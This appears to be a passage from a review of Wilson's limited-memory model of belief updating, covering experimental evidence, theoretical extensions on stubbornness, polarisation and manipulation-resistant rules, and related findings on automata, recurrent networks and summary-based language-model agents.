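The model's prediction is very close to what people did with the weakest signals, which they treated as about twice as strong as they were. But a single strong signal makes Wilson's agent more overconfident than people ever were in the experiments, whereas it made people too cautious. The agent becomes underconfident only after many signals that point the same way. People showed this kind of underconfidence too, since Augenblick and colleagues found in a further treatment that people underreacted to additional signals.

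Wilson suggests that when the strongest signals for H and L differ in strength, the agent reacts too much to the weaker one and too little to the stronger. This is true only in relative terms. In the earlier example, the forensic match is worth a factor of 4 and the alibi 2.25, but either one changes the odds by a factor of 9 when it moves the juror by one memory state, so the juror overreacts to both, and more to the alibi.

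There is little evidence that people follow the advice to ignore all but the strongest signals. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who could buy up to three signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Theorem 7 does not cover such a short sequence, but preferring weak signals would also hurt participants in a long one.

The same researchers found a related pattern in more than five million sports bets and in prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. The beliefs implied by this data moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little or about the right amount near the end. Market prices combine many people's beliefs and attitudes to risk, so they provide little evidence about anyone's memory.

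### Whether memory states are costly to people

*What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea 2020) tested the idea of a limited automaton more directly. Oprea paid people to carry out simple rules and then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing so again. One rule with two states was to choose *x* until the letter *a* appeared and then choose *y* for the rest of the round. A harder version required them to start over when *a* appeared again, and other rules had three states. People were substantially averse to complex rules, and their aversion depended partly on their experience and on whether they had to carry out the rule in their heads.

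Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, let people choose their own rules in a task where they had to learn which of several options paid best. Most used simpler rules, with fewer states than the optimal one. When a computer tracked past events for them, they switched to the most complex rules, which were optimal. This is good evidence that people find tracking states burdensome and simplify their behaviour to avoid it.

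It supports Wilson's premise but leaves her predictions open, and none of the experiments described here tests her model directly. A direct test would give people a fixed number of memory states, a stream of signals and a known chance that the process stops each period. The experimenter could then see whether people in the extreme states respond only occasionally to opposing signals, and whether they respond more often when the process is likely to stop soon.

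### Whether the biases are errors

After its first h-signal, the five-state agent believes H with probability 0.692, while an observer who has counted the signals knows that the probability should be 0.6. The agent has no such count, but its belief is right on average. When η is very small, H is true in about 69.2 percent of all cases where the process ends in memory state 4, mostly after far more than one signal.

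The same is true of the two readers of the capital-punishment reports. Their beliefs of 0.165 and 0.835 fit their memory states, even though this evidence should not have changed either reader's belief. Neither can know that the four reports cancelled out. If either reader adopted a different rule to prevent such cases, the chance of a correct final judgement would fall. Polarisation can also be defended without assuming limited memory. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that polarisation is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

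This defence is harder to extend to real people. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who saw only one signal had almost nothing to remember, and the correct belief was the signal's accuracy. Those who did worse on a test of careful reasoning made larger errors with both weak and strong signals, and practice reduced the errors. If people carry habits suited to long streams of evidence into the laboratory, those habits might explain some of the overreaction to weak signals, but not the underreaction to a single strong one.

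## Which results survive in other models and in artificial agents

Wilson proves most of her results for a termination probability close to zero. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, call the model elegant but object that the analysis is very complex and holds only in that limit. The objection has some merit, since a juror who expects only four witnesses should not ignore the weaker ones. Later work drops this restriction in special cases. It also changes the assumptions about the state of the world, the constraint on the agent and the source of the evidence.

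### Nearly conclusive evidence

An exact solution to Wilson's problem is hard to find because the rule of a Bayesian who remembers the full record usually needs unlimited memory. Hu proves that, with two signals and an inconclusive h-signal, this rule fits into a finite memory only when the l-signal is conclusive. In that case, he can solve for the best memory at every η.

Suppose an alibi proves innocence. It turns up in 20 percent of periods if the defendant is innocent and never if the defendant is guilty. The juror initially puts the probability of guilt at 25 percent. Each period without an alibi multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.25, so a Bayesian who remembers the full record favours guilt after five such periods. Following this rule takes seven memory states: five to count from zero to four, one for "guilty" and one for "proved innocent".

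A juror with fewer memory states should slow the count by randomizing, moving up with the same probability after every period without an alibi. For three memory states and η = 0.01, this probability is 26 percent according to Hu's formulas. The juror is then right 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for a Bayesian who remembers the full record.

Hu then adds a second, weaker signal for H. If it is weak enough, the agent should ignore it whatever the value of η, so this part of Wilson's result does not require η to be small. But if the two signals for H are similar in strength, responding to both can be best, even when η is tiny. An agent that has to skip some signals skips the stronger kind only once it ignores the weaker kind completely.

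The most striking change comes when the l-signal is nearly conclusive, as when a guilty defendant very occasionally produces a false alibi. If false alibis are rare enough for the given η, an alibi should still send the juror from any memory state straight to "innocent", and the juror should never leave that state. A juror who hears a false alibi then stays wrong permanently, which Hu calls information stubbornness, whereas a Bayesian who remembered every signal would eventually correct the mistake.

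In Wilson's theorem, by contrast, the agent moves one step at a time and can always move back. The two results are compatible because they take limits in different orders. Wilson fixes the strength of the signals and lets η shrink, while Hu fixes η and makes one signal more and more conclusive. If a false alibi turns up in one period in 100,000 and η is 0.01, only 0.1 percent of guilty defendants get one before the trial ends, so a juror who never reconsiders loses very little. If η is one in a million, 91 percent of guilty defendants get one, and the juror needs to be able to reconsider.

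In *Learning with Limited Memory*, Chatterjee and Hu (2021) let the agent choose when to stop and penalise delay. When one signal is conclusive, randomisation is again a good substitute for memory. But when the signals for H and L are almost equally strong, the best rule is deterministic and treats them as exactly equal, so that one h-signal cancels one l-signal. The agent should keep to this rule even if more memory is available. They also describe a 2019 model by Jehiel and Steiner, in which an agent with room for one observation either acts on it or discards it and draws another. The condition for optimal randomisation in that model resembles the one in Wilson's, where the agent is indifferent between staying in an extreme memory state and leaving it.

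### A changing world

In Wilson's model, the state of the world never changes, so the agent loses little by being stubborn. In *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, Monte and Said (2013) let the state switch between H and L with a fixed probability α each period. Their agent acts every period, learns from the resulting payoff, and cares about its long-run average payoff.

If α, the probability that the state of the world switches in a given period, is at least ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the signal's accuracy, two memory states are as good as a full record, and the agent follows the latest signal. Frequent switches make old evidence stale. In the long run, the belief of a Bayesian with a full record never rises above ρ for either state of the world, so a single opposing signal always brings it back to one half or below. The minimum switching rate is 24 percent of periods at an accuracy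 of 0.6 and about 1 percent at 0.99.

The best rule with two memory states follows the latest signal whatever the value of α. This agrees with Wilson, whose two-state agent also switches after every opposing signal. The interesting comparison is therefore with three memory states, where Monte and Said find the best rule among those that treat H and L symmetrically and never move against a signal. For an accuracy of 0.6, their conditions give:

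| Chance of a switch each period | Best rule with three memory states |
|---|---|
| Below 9.7% | Move one step at a time, but leave an extreme only sometimes |
| 9.7% to 16.2% | Move one step after every signal |
| Above 16.2% | Skip the middle and follow the latest signal |

In the first row, the probability of leaving an extreme memory state after an opposing signal is

√(2α / ((1 − 2α)ρ(1 − ρ))).

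This is very close to Wilson's result, since it also shrinks with the square root of a small probability. With a switch once in 10,000 periods and an accuracy of 0.6, it is 2.9 percent, compared with 1.4 percent in Wilson's model when η is 0.0001. Stubbornness and randomisation therefore survive when the world changes slowly, and disappear as changes become more frequent.

### Other limits on the agent

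Halpern and Pass obtain similar biases from a different constraint. Their agent remembers everything but loses a small amount of utility, c, for each signal it reads. Eventually another signal is worth less than c, so the agent stops reading and decides on the early evidence alone.

Polarisation follows in the same way. Suppose two people start with slightly different beliefs, and the early evidence favours one answer while the later evidence favours the other more strongly. The person who already leans towards the first answer soon becomes confident enough to stop reading, while the other continues and becomes convinced of the second.

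This explanation is much simpler than Wilson's and can produce the same numbers. If signals have an accuracy of 0.6 and reading each one lowers the agent's payoff by 1 percent of the value of a correct answer, the agent does best to stop reading once one kind of signal outnumbers the other by four. Its belief is then 0.835, the same belief at which Wilson's five-state agent almost stops responding. Wilson's agent will still occasionally change its mind later, which an agent who has stopped reading cannot do.

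Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the order of evidence. Their agent forecasts a fluctuating quantity whose long-run average it does not know. It sees the current value exactly but can access the past only through a noisy memory. The agent chooses what to store, subject to a penalty that increases with the information the memory carries, as measured by Shannon's mutual information (how much one random quantity reveals about another).

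The agent in this model gives too much weight to recent news and never learns the average, which an agent with perfect memory would eventually learn. Two forecasters with identical data also disagree, because the noise in their memories differs. The model predicts the strongest overreaction when successive values are only weakly related, and the laboratory results that the researchers cite show this pattern.

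The contrast with Wilson's model probably arises because the forecaster sees the latest value directly, while Wilson's agent can use a signal only if it changes the memory state. The forecaster can also adjust a number slightly instead of having to choose among a few memory states, as Wilson's agent does. Neither first-impression bias nor overreaction to news is a general consequence of limited memory.

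A single experiment could separate the three explanations, because they respond differently to changes in the task:

| Change in the task | Few memory states | Cost per signal | Costly storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a running tally of the signals they have read | Early evidence loses its extra weight | No change | Recent evidence loses its extra weight |
| Signals take no effort to read | No change | Early evidence loses its extra weight | No change |
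| Many opposing signals follow a firm conclusion | Occasional changes of mind | No response | Quick response |

The closest evidence is Banovetz and Oprea's experiment with computer tracking, but it does not show whether early or recent evidence had too much weight.

### A sender with an interest in the answer

Wilson's signals come from a neutral source. Liu and Miao (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality*, replace that source with a sender who knows the state of the world and always wants the receiver to choose H. One of their examples is a drug company seeking approval. The sender cannot fake a signal but decides in each period whether to produce another one. The receiver has a finite memory and commits to a rule. The sender knows both the rule and the receiver's current memory state.

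A rule like Wilson's is useless when the sender can keep producing signals until the receiver reaches a memory state that favours H, and then stop. Making exits from the extreme memory states rare does not help, because the sender can wait for one.

The receiver's best defence against manipulation is to have two absorbing memory states, one for each answer, and to choose L in all the others. If the sender stops early, it gets the answer it does not want, so it continues until the receiver reaches an absorbing state. Liu and Miao prove that this protection uses up exactly one memory state, so a receiver with m memory states can do as well as one with m − 1 and a neutral source. With five memory states and a signal accuracy of 0.6, the limit on the probability of a correct answer falls from 83.5 to 77.1 percent.

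To approach this limit, the receiver must be very reluctant to enter an absorbing memory state, which it can never leave. It stays just short of a decision, and even a signal that supports the decision rarely triggers it. If it entered readily, it would be right only 69.2 percent of the time. Wilson's agent, by contrast, reaches its extreme states easily and seldom leaves them.

Polarisation survives and no longer requires different starting points. Two receivers who follow the same rule and see the same signals can end up with opposite answers by chance. But the result assumes that receivers lose nothing by waiting. A receiver under time pressure could not hesitate for so long.

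### Artificial agents

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) simulate small automata in a changing world. In each round the automaton chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Times switch between good and bad with a probability of 0.001 per round. The automaton gets a signal about the times only after taking the risky action, so when it is playing safe it must occasionally take a risk to find out whether times have improved.

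There are four signals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times and the same probabilities in reverse order in bad times. The automata ignore the middle two signals, move up after the best and move down after the worst. The average payoff was above 0.4 with five memory states and above 0.15 with two. The highest possible average is 0.5, since times are good in only half the rounds, and choosing at random yields 0.

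These results show that an agent can do well with very little memory while ignoring weak signals, but not that ignoring them is optimal, because the researchers built this behavior into the automata and did not find the best possible rule. The researchers also argue that the extreme memory states should not be sticky, since the agent has to notice when the world changes. Monte and Said's exact solution suggests that some stickiness can still be optimal. With the same switching probability and an accuracy of 0.8, their three-state agent leaves an extreme state after only 11 percent of opposing signals, though in their model the signals never stop.

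The conference poster *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias* (Maechler, Soni and Stocker, 2026) describes agents that learned this bias without anyone building it in. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward in its activity. The researchers limited this memory by adding noise to every neuron at every step. The task was to estimate the average of a distribution from a series of samples, after first judging which side of a boundary the average lay on.

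Training rewarded only accurate estimates, but networks with access to their own earlier judgement learned to rely on it, which biased their estimates. They still made smaller errors than networks without that access, because the judgement served as a compressed record of samples that noise had partly erased. This resembles Wilson's explanation, although the networks have noisy memories instead of a fixed number of memory states. The comparison networks had less information, so the experiment shows that an earlier conclusion is useful as memory and that using it introduces bias.

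Some language-model agents also work with limited memory, keeping a written summary of a long task and rewriting it as new information arrives. *ABBEL* (2025) compares such agents with ones that can see the whole history. The agents with summaries did worse because their summaries left out information or introduced errors. In one setting, grading the quality of the summaries during training closed the gap.

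The belief of an agent that relies on a summary of its history has the same structure as in Wilson's model. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a mixture of the beliefs that fit each history that could have led to the same summary. But a summary can take far more forms than Wilson's few memory states, and the model that writes it has not computed the best rule for the task. Wilson's agent discards information deliberately and never records anything wrongly. A poor summary can therefore make an agent less accurate without producing any of Wilson's biases.

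### Who designs the rule, and how large the memory is

Wilson's agent can remember almost nothing, yet it follows a rule that takes difficult mathematics to find. Who is supposed to have found it?

The agent need not have worked out its rule itself. Liu and Miao suggest that an institution could design such a rule or that evolution could shape it, and the recurrent networks acquired theirs through training. Wilson's consistency result ensures that an agent following the best rule never gains from a single departure, a property Hu's proofs also rely on. This explains why an agent would keep a good rule once it had one, but not how it would find one. With even prior odds, an agent that ignores all signals and always chooses H also meets this condition, since no single change of memory state would improve its payoff. An agent that makes only small corrections to its rule may therefore never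 reach the best one.

Finding a good use of limited memory can be hard even for a computer. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies a more general problem, in which an agent must sort many situations into K memory states. It proves that deciding whether K states are enough for a given standard of performance is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It proposes that the agent learn from experience and split a memory state only when the data show that two situations in it need different actions. Wilson's problem is much more regular, and approximate rules may be good enough. In the simulations by Halpern and colleagues, automata with more than five memory states did about as well when they kept the exploration rate that was best for five. The designer objection is therefore stronger against the exact optimum than against the general pattern of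 behaviour.

The other objection is that Wilson assumes the number of memory states instead of explaining it. Halpern and colleagues point out that the agent would choose the number if each state reduced its payoff. Suppose the reduction is 3 percent of the value of a correct answer. With a signal accuracy of 0.6 and a very small η, Wilson's agent would choose seven states, because the seventh raises the chance of being right by 3.6 percentage points and the eighth by only 2.5.

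Choosing the number of memory states is less straightforward when the world changes. At the same accuracy, if the state of the world switches in 16.2 to 18.5 percent of periods, Monte and Said's results imply that adding a third memory state does not help, but adding a third and fourth together does. An agent that considered adding one memory state at a time would stop at two, however easy it was to add more.

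A model that penalizes the use of memory must assume the size of the penalty instead of the number of memory states. Researchers could measure that penalty with experiments like Oprea's on people's aversion to complex rules. Estimating the number of states from people's beliefs is harder, because someone who stops responding to new signals at a belief of 0.835 might have five memory states, or might have perfect memory but find that reading each signal takes a little effort.
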